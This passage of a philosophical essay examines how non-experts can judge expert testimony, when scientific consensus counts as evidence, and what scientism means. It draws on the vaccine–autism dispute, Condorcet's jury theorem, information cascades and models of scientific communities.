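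The critics have a poor record of prediction. By 2001, manufacturers had removed thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from nearly all routine childhood vaccines in the United States, and people who blamed it for autism expected cases to fall. David Kirby, a journalist whose 2005 book popularised the theory, said it would suffer a severe blow if the number of young children with autism in California's records had not declined by 2007. The number kept rising. But vaccine researchers have found real harms, including the bowel obstructions linked to the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, even though it caused only about one extra case per 10,000 infants. This is good evidence that they look for side effects and report them, although autism is harder to study because it appears gradually and has many causes.

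Together, the tests clearly favour Hviid today, but they would have been much less help in 1998. Wakefield had a new paper in a leading journal, a post at a London medical school and no publicly known conflict of interest, and Deer's first report came six years later. A careful parent would have had to rely mainly on the fact that most other experts disagreed with him. The tests work best after somebody has investigated, but parents have to decide about vaccination while their children are young.

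### Needing expertise to recognise expertise

Some philosophers doubt that novices can judge experts at all. The most pessimistic is Elijah Millgram, whose book *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) is the subject of Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*. Millgram argues that every discipline has its own standards for a good argument, and that only its members can apply them. A dean approving a new professor in an unfamiliar subject depends on the department's recommendation. Even the department may count the candidate's publications instead of reading them, which leaves the judgement to specialists elsewhere. Practical decisions are harder still to assess because they combine several disciplines. The choice of shielding for a nuclear reactor may depend on particle physics, chemistry and engineering, and no single person can check the whole argument.

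C. Thi Nguyen replies that experts produce results as well as arguments, and anyone can judge some of the results. He can't follow what an aeronautical engineer says, but he trusts the field because planes rarely crash. That gives him a reason to trust the field's licences and journals. Non-experts can't test particle physics this way, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work, so anyone who trusts the engineers has a reason to trust the physicists.

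Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* considers fields that have neither a public test of expertise nor a link to a field with one. On these "cognitive islands", which may include morality and art, people need expertise to find experts. Their existing mistakes then lead them to bad advisers, who make the mistakes worse, and this can happen even to diligent, honest people. Nguyen suggests that a member of the Ku Klux Klan who wants moral advice, for example, will probably choose somebody who corrupts him further.

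People without training can understand some of the evidence about vaccines, so vaccine science isn't an island. Doctors in the United States reported about half a million cases of measles a year before the vaccine arrived in 1963, and fewer than 100 in 2000. The decline shows that the vaccine prevents measles, but a vaccine could do that and still cause a rare harm. The public tests of whether vaccines cause autism are indirect and hard to interpret. Nguyen calls such areas "cognitive swamps", and his example is high finance before the crash of 2008.

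### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman and Anderson chose sensible criteria and that people use them. He objects that the criteria only extend trust a person already has. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they employ, and someone who trusts medical regulators will stop listening to a doctor they have struck off. But many of Wakefield's supporters use the same criteria and reach the opposite conclusion. They distrust the regulators, so they regard his punishment as persecution and may trust him more because of it.

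Levy argues that dissenters in a long-running dispute usually have an answer to every test. They can say that the consensus is groupthink, that journals reject their papers to protect the orthodox view, and that scientists depend on grants. They can also recruit people with excellent credentials. Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of the mRNA technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines, became a favourite of the vaccines' opponents. A novice may suspect that the charge of groupthink is false, but to be sure, she would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which differs between specialities.

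An experiment that Anderson describes supports Levy. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs of supposed climate authors, along with their strong academic credentials. When an author said that global warming was a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called the author a trustworthy expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. Anderson thinks such people can assess experts well but are not disposed to, while Levy thinks better dispositions would not be enough.

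Levy supports this conclusion with an idea from Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing*. Epistemic trespassers are experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. The standard example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted vitamin C for benefits that medical experts denied. Levy uses the term only for experts, though Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, also apply it to untrained novices. He argues that if even experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices must be at least as unreliable. A novice who decides whether a consensus is independent enough, or whose funding is more corrupting, is judging a question that takes expertise. Levy thinks that anyone who has reached a verdict in this way has a reason to distrust it.

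Trespassers can be hard to identify. The physicist William Happer denies that humans are causing climate change, and some philosophers dismiss him as an outsider, but Levy points out that climate science uses a great deal of physics. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries. This matters because a field that decides who may criticise it can protect its own mistakes. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, allow outsiders to judge another field more often than most philosophers do, but only if they have relevant skills and a good sense of when and to whom they should defer, conditions that few novices would meet.

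### What Goldman can reply

Goldman's best reply is that anyone can check some track records. Eclipses happen when astronomers predict they will, bridges stay up, and measles nearly disappeared from countries that vaccinated against it. People who distrust universities can observe these things for themselves or ask their grandparents. Levy accepts this for simple cases but thinks it rarely settles a serious dispute. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. He adds that if a track record could settle a dispute, it would usually have done so already.

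That last point partly counts in Goldman's favor. Nobody needs a philosopher's help to choose between astronomers and astrologers when predicting an eclipse, because people can already judge them by their track records. If philosophers test Goldman's criteria only on disputes that the criteria haven't settled, the criteria will look weaker than they are. New disputes also keep appearing, and people keep encountering old ones for the first time. A woman who has just had her first child may never have thought about vaccines and autism before, and if she has no firm view about whom to trust, half an hour with Goldman's list could help her a great deal.

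Levy also exaggerates how much expertise the criteria require. Learning that lawyers paid Wakefield, or that a prediction about California failed, takes no knowledge of immunology. The parent has to trust a journalist or a state's records, so Levy is right that the parent is extending trust she already had. But she is relying on sources outside the dispute, which is better than siding with the doctors she already preferred. Goldman needs only some evidence that favours one expert over another, and these sources provide it.

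The reply fails for people who distrust the newspapers, the courts and official records as well as the scientists. For them, Levy recommends changing the environment rather than the advice, so that the signs of trustworthiness people already use become more accurate. He compares this to the trade associations and laws that developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller personally. He admits that this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power. The changes to the CDC's website are a good reason to take that danger seriously.

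## When agreement among scientists is evidence of truth

A parent who learns that medical societies in many countries see no link between vaccines and autism still has to decide how much their agreement proves. The rule for updating on one expert's word also works for a whole profession. Suppose she starts out thinking a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and scientists would agree on it 80 per cent of the time if it were true. If they would agree on it only 5 per cent of the time if it were false, their consensus should raise her confidence to 94 per cent (80 ÷ 85). If they would agree on it 40 per cent of the time if it were false, her confidence should rise to only 67 per cent (80 ÷ 120).

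Even if the scientists are equally numerous and sincere in both cases, they could have agreed on something false more easily in one than in the other. Nobody can look up how likely such an error is, but philosophers and economists have worked out a good deal about what makes it more or less likely.

### How much the numbers help

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting the judgment of large groups in 1785. His jury theorem applies when people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely than not to be right. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

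The 98 per cent is an average over all the votes that 101 people might produce. Someone who knows the actual vote should use the margin instead. Each supporter multiplies the odds by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40), and each opponent divides them by 1.5. A vote of 51 to 50 is therefore no stronger evidence than one person's opinion, while a vote of 61 to 40 makes the odds about 5,000 to 1.

A scientific consensus is usually much more lopsided than 61 to 40. A group of 101 independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time would almost never split 97 to 4, so scientists who split that way either are individually right far more often or have not judged independently. A few dissenters are normal even among excellent judges. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, imagines 100 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of believing a claim. All 100 will almost never agree, but more than 90 nearly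 always will.

Scientists' errors are seldom fully independent. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when one person's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 when everybody errs together. If n equally good judges each estimate a quantity, and every pair has the same correlation, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging the estimates of

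n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. Another 900 judges would bring it only to 9.9, and no number of judges could take it past 10.

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. A majority of nine independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time is right about 73 per cent of the time, well short of 98 per cent. The formula also treats every pair of judges alike, whereas scientists belong to laboratories and schools of thought. People who argue about consensus seldom know r. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, even philosophers who disagree about whether majorities matter have not estimated how much harm dependence does.

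Almost complete agreement can be very weak evidence of truth. Skeptic uses the example of the claim that four out of five dentists recommend sugarless gum. Many of those dentists may never have read a study of gum, and may recommend it because they have heard that other dentists do. Economists call the extreme form of this an information cascade. Suppose 100 dentists announce their opinions in turn. Each has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and has heard the earlier opinions but not the clues behind them. Once one opinion is two votes ahead, the next dentist should adopt it even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one, and so should everyone after her.

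Nearly all 100 dentists will then agree, but about 31 per cent of the time they will agree on the wrong answer. The first two clues are both right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent of the time. If they differ, the outcome depends on the next two in the same way, so the chance of agreeing on the wrong answer is 16 ÷ (36 + 16), or about 31 per cent. The profession's agreement is therefore worth exactly as much as agreement between two independent dentists, even though nobody has been lazy or dishonest.

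### Whether a borrowed opinion adds anything

Goldman, who warned novices against simply counting experts, argued that a second opinion adds nothing to the first when it comes from a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first expert, someone who is just as likely to adopt the expert's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Even someone who agrees with the expert only 80 per cent of the time fits this definition, if she does so at the same rate whether the expert is right or wrong.

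Take again the expert who is right nine times in ten and raises a listener's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. A second expert then agrees with her:

| How the second expert forms an opinion | Chance of agreeing if the first is right | Chance of agreeing if the first is wrong | Listener's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the first 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 90% |
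| Checks the first and catches half her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Works separately and is right nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 99% |

So the second expert does not have to start from scratch. Her agreement is some evidence if she listened to the first expert's reasons, thought of objections and found that they failed, because she could have discovered a mistake. Goldman thought scientists generally criticise one another enough to justify some presumption that their agreement is evidence. But he would not believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

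Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that dependent opinions often do count. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, says this reply relies on "meta-expertise", the ability to tell who the experts are. Suppose most climate scientists believe humans are warming the planet only because a few colleagues convinced them, while a smaller number of dissenters have each studied the evidence. Coady would still side with the majority, because climate scientists are good at judging which colleagues to believe, and so their choice of whom to believe is some evidence.

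Goldman could accept much of this, because a scientist who tends to follow colleagues when they are right and ignore them when they are wrong is not a non-discriminating reflector. But judging colleagues by their general ability does not protect against the mistakes that able people make. Once a listener knows that a researcher is highly respected, hearing that another hundred scientists trust her gives little further reason to believe her result, unless some of them have examined it.

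Lackey went further than Coady and doubted that anyone needs a rule against counting dependent opinions. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam. A student who wants to cheat sees that Beth and Chad have written one answer and Anna another, but Chad copied his from Beth. If Chad first checked Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement provides a little evidence for her answer. If he would have copied anybody, his agreement provides none, because he is not thinking rationally. Lackey saw no need to appeal to dependence in either case.

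Barnett answers with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, tells it from the way the chicken moves its head. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, a bystander should think the two equally likely. Even if the millions discovered their method separately, their opinions count as one, because anybody who knew the method and had heard one opinion could have predicted the rest.

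This is a convincing reply to Lackey, and Goldman's test gives the same result, because the second user of the strut method will agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong. It also shows that scientists can fail to be independent even if they have never talked to one another. Skeptic's discussion of diet soda is a realistic example. Dozens of studies have found that people who drink it have more health problems, but people may switch to diet soda because they are already overweight or diabetic. A hundred teams could make the same comparison without communicating, and all their studies would have the same flaw. Together they would rule out chance much better than one team could, but would hardly do better at ruling out bias.

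### What else could explain the agreement

Miller thinks people should ask what explains a scientific consensus. If the best explanation is that the scientists know the truth, an outsider can reasonably believe them. But the scientists may have been lucky, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. The available evidence, or a prejudice they share, may have misled them all. Or they may have decided to agree in public for reasons unrelated to the truth.

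Some philosophers think that a large and varied group is unlikely to agree on a mistake, because its members' biases would pull in different directions. Miller's counterexample is the belief, held for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria cause them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients took continually, and had little interest in a cure that took a single course of antibiotics. These influences were independent, but they all favoured the same wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to persuade his colleagues, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work.

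Miller proposes that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold: the scientists share standards, their evidence is varied, and they are socially diverse. All three are matters of degree, and a consensus that meets them can still be wrong.

Scientists need shared standards so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo signed a document that left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so their signatures were not much evidence of common belief. Physicists all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it means. Miller would say they have a consensus about the predictions but not about the interpretation. This distinction is also useful when somebody says that "the science" is settled, because scientists may agree about a measurement but not about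 its cause.

The evidence is varied when it comes from methods that would go wrong in different ways. Toxicologists who study animals and epidemiologists who study patients can both make mistakes, but they seldom make the same ones. Studies like Hviid's, which compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children, could mislead if the parents who refuse vaccines differ from other parents. Another study found that autism diagnoses in the city of Yokohama kept rising among children born after Japan stopped using the MMR vaccine in 1993. That study has its own weaknesses, such as changes in diagnosis, but parents' choices could not have produced its result.

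Miller requires only that the evidence appear to agree and that scientists have not ignored or suppressed contrary results. He thinks requiring actual agreement would be too demanding, because experts can reasonably weigh different kinds of evidence in several ways and have no neutral way to choose among them. This makes the condition easier to apply, but apparent agreement is also easier to fake. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies, chemical analysis and other methods. If tobacco companies turned out to have funded all of this research, the variety of methods would no longer be reassuring.

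Miller relies on social diversity to protect against that. He would want the agreement to include scientists with and without industry money, and smokers as well as non-smokers. Diversity also guards against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial. One objection is that physics and chemistry made great progress when nearly all their practitioners were men from a few rich countries. Miller replies that such fields may have overlooked alternatives, as biologists did when they pictured the egg as passively waiting for the sperm. This reply works better for biology than for physics. For an outsider, diversity of funding and employers is probably the most useful part of the condition, because she can often look up who funded and employed the scientists and see how that might have changed the result.

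Scientists can sometimes arrange to work independently of one another. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes how astronomers made the first picture of a black hole, released in 2019. Four teams separately turned the telescope data into images, so that none would be influenced by what the others expected to see. The astronomers also varied their methods and starting assumptions, and the ring around the black hole kept appearing. This was good evidence that no single team or method had created the ring, but it could not expose a fault in the data that all four teams used.

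Methods that look different can also share a flaw. Computer simulations of dark matter agree that it becomes sharply concentrated at the centres of galaxies, which conflicts with observations. Galison and colleagues cite researchers who suspect the simulations agree because they approximate the equations in similar ways.

In *Value of independence between experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, both of which people often call independence. Both make a mistaken consensus less likely by increasing the variety of criticism. But Wright rejects a supposed proof that groups of experts who decide for themselves are more reliable, partly because it confuses deciding for oneself with statistical independence. The chicken experts, for example, all decide for themselves, but their errors are not statistically independent because they all make the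 same mistakes.

Scientists may also claim more agreement than they have. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, in which leading geneticists gave an agreed position on how many mutations different doses would cause. John Beatty, who studied the panel's deliberations, found that its members had disagreed about how to calculate the figures and how uncertain the figures were, and had kept this from the public. According to Miller, they did so because they feared that physicists would claim radiation safety as their own subject if the geneticists looked divided, and because they thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

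Both reasons would have applied whatever radiation does to genes, so the geneticists would probably have published a united statement in any case, and their unity gave readers little evidence that the figures were right. The figures could still have been right, and the geneticists may really have agreed a good deal, but readers could not tell how much. They would have learned more from a list of each geneticist's estimate. A committee whose job is to produce a consensus statement will usually produce one, so readers should be cautious about official consensus statements in general.

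### When disagreement is a good sign

The geneticists assumed that visible disagreement would make people trust them less. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement can be a reason to trust experts more. His example is the dispute among climate scientists about whether global warming had temporarily paused, which sceptics cited as a reason to doubt climate science as a whole. Dellsén thinks the dispute made the scientists' consensus on human-caused warming more credible, because people who merely followed one another would probably have agreed about the pause too.

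To extend the opening example, suppose a field is equally likely to be critical or conformist. Both kinds of field accept 80 per cent of true claims by consensus, but critical fields accept only 5 per cent of false ones and conformist fields accept 40 per cent. Someone who thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely, then learns that there is a consensus for it but not which kind of field it came from, should become 78 per cent confident. Now suppose that 80 per cent of critical fields have an open dispute about some neighbouring question, but only 20 per cent of conformist ones do. If she finds such a dispute, her confidence should rise to 87 per cent, and if she finds none, it should fall to 71 per cent.

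The result depends on the assumption that disputes are more common in critical fields. Dellsén acknowledges this, and supports the assumption by arguing that scientists who agree on one thing without good evidence are likely to agree on other things too. He also gives two arguments that do not require probabilities. First, deference to leaders explains agreement but not disagreement, whereas careful assessment of the evidence explains both. Second, scientists who disagree about neighbouring questions probably have different background assumptions, so their agreement on the main claim does not depend on any one set of assumptions.

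Dellsén argues that rational experts can disagree because they often have different evidence. Some climate scientists work with different models, for example, and others study historical records. This is a reply to the possible objection that disagreement is a sign of irrationality, since fully rational experts with the same evidence would always agree. Even if some experts are irrational, the rational ones have accepted the consensus claim too.

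Dellsén's argument applies only to disputes within the same field, so physicists' disagreements about God are irrelevant to their consensus on physics. It also supports the conclusion that the scientists' evidence justifies their claim, which is not quite the same as the claim being true. A more serious problem is that a field can split into two camps that each follow a leader. Disagreement between the camps would not indicate how carefully anyone had examined the evidence, although a claim that both accepted would at least have the support of two leaders rather than one. A dispute about the evidence for the consensus claim itself may be a reason to doubt that claim.

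### Models of scientific communities

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used computer simulations to study how communities settle on a theory. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) explains his model, which he adapted from two economists. In the model, a group of doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, though they do not know this. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, she gives her patients whichever treatment she thinks is better, shares her results with the doctors she is connected to, and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

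The doctors can get stuck on the wrong treatment. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and a doctor tries it on ten patients, it will cure fewer than five of them about a quarter of the time. Enough bad luck early on can persuade everyone to return to the old treatment, and then nobody gathers the evidence that could correct the mistake. Zollman found in 2007 that communities whose members all saw each other's results agreed faster than less connected ones but were wrong more often, because a misleading result reached everyone at once.

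In a 2010 paper he concluded that science benefits from "transient diversity", in which researchers disagree for long enough to test every plausible theory properly and then agree. Some stubbornness can therefore help a community, though too much prevents it from ever agreeing. The model gives outsiders a reason to ask how a consensus formed. A consensus that formed quickly, on little data, and ended research on the alternative is weaker evidence than one that formed after years of competition between theories.

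Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, meaning there are few scientists, small studies and little difference between the theories. On easier problems, sharing all results does little harm. The doctors in Zollman's model also never test a treatment they believe is worse, while real researchers often run trials that compare both treatments directly.

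O'Connor and Weatherall changed the model so that scientists distrust evidence from people who disagree with them. When Ian reports a result, Jill's new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = (her trust in the report × what she would believe if the result is real) + (her distrust × what she would believe if it is not).

Jill trusts Ian less as the gap between their opinions grows, and beyond a certain gap she ignores him completely. Suppose Ian begins 60 per cent confident that a new treatment is better, and Jill begins 30 per cent confident. Ian tests it on ten patients and gets seven successes. His confidence rises to 88 per cent, but hers rises only to 45. Both moved in the same direction, but the gap between them widened from 30 points to 43, so she will trust his next result even less.

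In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, every community without distrust reached agreement, usually on the better treatment. With distrust, 40 per cent of communities across all settings agreed on the better treatment, 10 per cent agreed on the worse one, and 50 per cent split permanently. When the distrust was too mild for a permanent split, agreement still took two or three times as long. All the scientists were honest, wanted the same thing and saw all the data. O'Connor and Weatherall compare the result to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which most doctors and a minority who prescribe long courses of antibiotics dismiss each other's evidence.

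Distrust matters for the Bayesian test because it makes scientists less likely to agree on a claim even when it is true. In a field with such distrust, the lack of a consensus is only weak evidence against the claim. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking their percentages too seriously, since they depend on the model's settings, and a community with a single permanent dissenter counts as split. They also don't recommend trusting everybody. They describe another model, by Holman and Bruner, in which one member always produces biased results, as a tobacco company might. In that model, the honest scientists do better if they can learn to discount that member's evidence.

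Scientists often leave negative results unpublished. Silas Nissen and colleagues modelled the consequences in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016). In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and the community treats it as a fact once the published results make it seem probable enough. False claims often become accepted facts in the model unless journals publish enough of the negative results.

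Suppose researchers test a false claim 1,000 times, with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive each time. They will get about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If they publish every positive result but only one in twenty of the negative ones, readers will see about 50 positives and 48 negatives. If the tests would detect a true effect 80 per cent of the time, each positive multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 (80 ÷ 5), while each negative divides them by only 4.75 (95 ÷ 20). Readers who take the literature at face value will become almost certain that the false claim is true. On these figures, researchers would have to publish more than about 9 per cent of their negative results for the published results to count against the claim on average.

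These readers are more naive than most scientists, who know that negative results go unpublished and often hear about failures from colleagues. Other researchers may also notice a problem when they rely on a false claim in their own work, which cannot happen in a model with only one claim. The danger is therefore greatest for findings that nobody builds on. Nissen and colleagues also found that true and false claims became easier to tell apart if journals grew more willing to publish negative results as a claim came closer to acceptance.

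## What scientism is and the arguments over it

A person can have good reason to trust a scientific consensus and still trust science too much, or on too many subjects, a fault critics call scientism. Some philosophers proudly accept the label, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### The history and senses of the word

In the mid-nineteenth century, "scientism" meant only a scientist's habits and way of speaking. The philosopher Haack (2012) writes in *Six Signs of Scientism* that the word acquired a negative tone in the early twentieth century, mainly in response to grand promises that the methods of physics would transform the study of human behaviour.

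The economist Friedrich Hayek made the complaint famous in *Scientism and the Study of Society* (1942), the first of three articles. He used the word for the "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science" by people who study society. In a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *Against Scientism*, he called this a "very prejudiced approach", because its followers claim to know the best way to investigate a subject before they have considered it. Hayek thought that economists understand people partly by introspection, which doesn't help astronomers understand planets. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he blamed scientism for the belief that governments could guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high, which economists still argue about. He was criticising social scientists who copied physicists, not members of the public who believed what physicists said.

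Later writers used the word more widely, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientism* lists six senses. Three are claims about knowledge: that science is the only source of it (strong scientism), that science is the best source (weak scientism), and that science can in principle answer every question. A fourth is the claim that nothing is real unless science has discovered it. A fifth is valuing science too highly or deferring to it too much. A sixth is the view that science provides conclusive guidance for action, so that rational policymakers would simply "follow the science".

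A person can hold one of these views without the others. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, for example, accepts strong scientism. But when the biologist Richard Dawkins called science one of the supreme things that make life worth living, Rosenberg dismissed this as a delusion that puts science in the place of religion. Strong scientism even makes it harder to say that science should guide action. Rosenberg believes that physics is the whole truth about reality and that there is no difference between right and wrong. If he is right, no study could show that anyone ought to vaccinate a child.

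Makuła (2022) argues in *Is There an Alternative to Moderate Scientism?* that the thesis about existence does imply one of the others, since anyone who thinks that only the things described by natural science exist must also think that only natural science gives knowledge of reality. This doesn't follow, because a child who has never heard of particles can see that a cup is on the table, even if the cup consists of nothing but particles.

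### Is science the only source of knowledge?

Rosenberg defines scientism as the conviction that scientific methods are the only reliable ways to gain knowledge of anything. The best-known objection is that this claim undermines itself. It is a philosophical claim that no experiment has established, so if it is true, nobody knows it. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, faced a similar objection. They held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could in principle confirm it, and critics replied that no observation could confirm that principle.

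The argument doesn't prove that strong scientism is false. A claim can be true even if nobody knows it, so someone could still hold strong scientism as a guess, though they would have trouble giving anyone else a reason to agree.

Everyday counterexamples are more damaging. A mother knows that her toddler likes being tickled. Makuła knows that he has never been to the moon and that pawns capture diagonally. He adds that people find out when a bus is due by reading the timetable, not by observing the stop in different weather. Scientists need this kind of knowledge too, since a chemist has to know which flask she has just picked up. A defender who replied that this isn't "real" knowledge would only be proposing a new use for the word.

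Rosenberg trusts science because scientists check and correct one another's claims. This suggests an answer to the self-refutation argument. The reliability of science may itself be an empirical finding, since people can check how reliable a method has been. But science's good record doesn't show that all other methods are unreliable. And the evidence that scientists have corrected their errors comes largely from history, which Rosenberg regards as a confused product of the brain's bias toward stories.

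The philosopher James Ladyman, who with Don Ross has described his own admiration for science as "frank scientism", treats scientism as a "stance", meaning a set of attitudes and a strategy for forming beliefs. The strategy includes ignoring metaphysical claims that have no connection to fundamental physics. A strategy is neither true nor false, so it can't be a truth that nobody knows, and this avoids the contradiction. But Ladyman still has to persuade other people, partly on philosophical grounds, to adopt his strategy instead of one that also trusts historians and eyewitnesses.

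Maarten Boudry, another philosopher, defines science broadly enough to include history, the humanities and everyday common sense, because their methods are continuous with those of scientists. He excludes theology as too detached. On this definition, the mother who tickles her toddler is no longer a counterexample. But Kidd points out in *Doing Away With Scientism* that a person who says only science gives knowledge must either count historians and philosophers as scientists, which makes the claim much weaker than it seemed, or admit that there are other ways of knowing. In *The Problem with Scientism* (Blog of the APA), the philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci describes learning his way around the New York subway by years of trial and error. He says people can call that science, but they will sound ridiculous.

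Boudry's version is the easiest to defend but the least useful to someone appealing to science. If careful everyday observation counts as science, a mother who noticed a change in her son after an injection can also say she is following the science.

Rik Peels suggests that scientism would be more plausible if science could show that common-sense beliefs are illusions, for example by explaining moral beliefs as products of evolution. Researchers still dispute such results. Even if some hold up, they will count against particular beliefs but won't establish that science is the only source of knowledge.

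### Is science the best source of knowledge?

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks that critics of scientism define it in a way that assumes it is wrong. If scientism means "exaggerated" deference to science, it is a mistake by definition, just as abortion is wrong for anyone who defines it as murder. In *What's so bad about Scientism?*, Mizrahi proposes a version that people can argue about, weak scientism, which holds that scientific knowledge is the best knowledge we have. Weak scientism doesn't refute itself, because it allows for other kinds of knowledge. By "knowledge" Mizrahi means what academic disciplines publish, so what a toddler knows is irrelevant to the claim.

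Mizrahi argues that science produces more and better research than the arts and humanities. The arts and humanities produced 1 to 3 per cent of American research articles between 1996 and 2014. In the figures he uses, 82 per cent of humanities articles are never cited, compared with 32 per cent in social science, 27 per cent in natural science and 12 per cent in medicine.

These figures measure activity better than they measure knowledge. A field with twenty times as many researchers will probably publish about twenty times as many articles, even if the articles are no better. Mizrahi's definition of knowledge includes books, where humanities scholars publish much of their work, but his count leaves them out. Researchers also often cite mistakes. In 2005 two psychologists, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada, claimed that people need 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one to flourish.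 Three critics later published a rebuttal, but Pigliucci found in 2018 that the original paper still had far more citations than the rebuttal. By Mizrahi's measure, the mistake would rank above its correction. He can't easily drop the measure. When one critic, Bernard Wills, said he didn't care about the quantitative argument, Mizrahi replied that it was integral to the case.

The argument from quality is stronger. Mizrahi says that successful scientific theories explain puzzling things, let people intervene in nature and make correct new predictions. Einstein's theory of relativity does all three. It explains planetary orbits, satellite navigation depends on it, and it predicted that massive objects would bend light. Mizrahi compares relativity with the philosophical view that a world exists outside our minds, which about 82 per cent of philosophers in one survey accepted. That view predicts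 nothing new, and nobody has used it to build anything.

However, Mizrahi is comparing one of the best theories in physics with a belief that nobody holds for its practical uses. Other comparisons would give different results. Makuła thinks history is generally less reliable than climate science, but he sees no reason to doubt what historians have established about the Holocaust. Those findings are far more secure than the typical new finding in psychology. Mathematics is also a problem for Mizrahi unless he counts it as a science. The proof that there is no largest prime number predicts no observation, yet it is more certain than any theory in physics.

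A critic might also say that other disciplines aren't trying to succeed in these ways. Mizrahi replies that every discipline tries to explain things, and that a good explanation in any field is unified, coherent, simple and testable. He searched the JSTOR archive of academic journals for "explain" and related words, and found them in about 37 per cent of humanities articles, 37 per cent of social science articles and 31 per cent of science and mathematics articles. But a word count can't show that all these authors want the same kind of explanation. A historian explains why Caesar crossed the Rubicon by describing what he wanted and feared, and doesn't need a law that predicts when other generals will act the same way.

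Brown (2018), in *Defending Some Objections to Moti Mizrahi’s Arguments for Weak Scientism, Part 2*, objects to the number of philosophical assumptions in Mizrahi's argument, including the assumption that academic knowledge can be measured at all. Mizrahi answers that an argument can use philosophical assumptions without being philosophical, just as an argument for God's existence can mention the Big Bang without being scientific. He may be right about that, but the assumption that knowledge can be measured still needs a defence, and it is one of the weakest parts of his case.

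Even if science is better on average, weak scientism is little help in deciding how far to trust a particular claim. Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine was published science, but the journalism that revealed lawyers had paid him was much more reliable.

### Haack's six signs

Haack uses "scientism" in the sense that Mizrahi dislikes, to mean uncritical deference to science. She agrees that scientism in this sense is bad by definition. She says the real question is when deference becomes excessive, and offers six signs that it has.

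One is using "scientific" as a general term of praise. Haack mentions a historian who found no evidence that the Greeks had borrowed their philosophy from Egypt and called the idea "unscientific", when she meant that it was unfounded. Using "scientific" as praise can also help bad ideas spread. Pigliucci's example is eugenics, which gained support because its advocates presented it as science. American authorities forcibly sterilised 64,000 people under eugenic laws between 1907 and 1963.

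Another sign is borrowing the look of science without its substance. A 1960 book on the psychology of crime gave the formula C = (T + S)/R, in which a criminal act equals a person's criminal tendencies plus his situation, divided by his resistance. Without a way to measure any of these things, the equation only makes a vague idea look precise. Haack does not object to borrowing from science when it helps, as when historians used a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to compare the ink in early printed Bibles.

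Haack is also suspicious of people preoccupied with drawing a sharp line between science and pseudoscience. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. For years he said the theory of evolution failed this test, then changed his mind. Haack thinks taking contrary evidence seriously is a mark of honest inquiry in any field. A historian who destroys a document because it contradicts his argument is as dishonest as a scientist who leaves out a contrary result.

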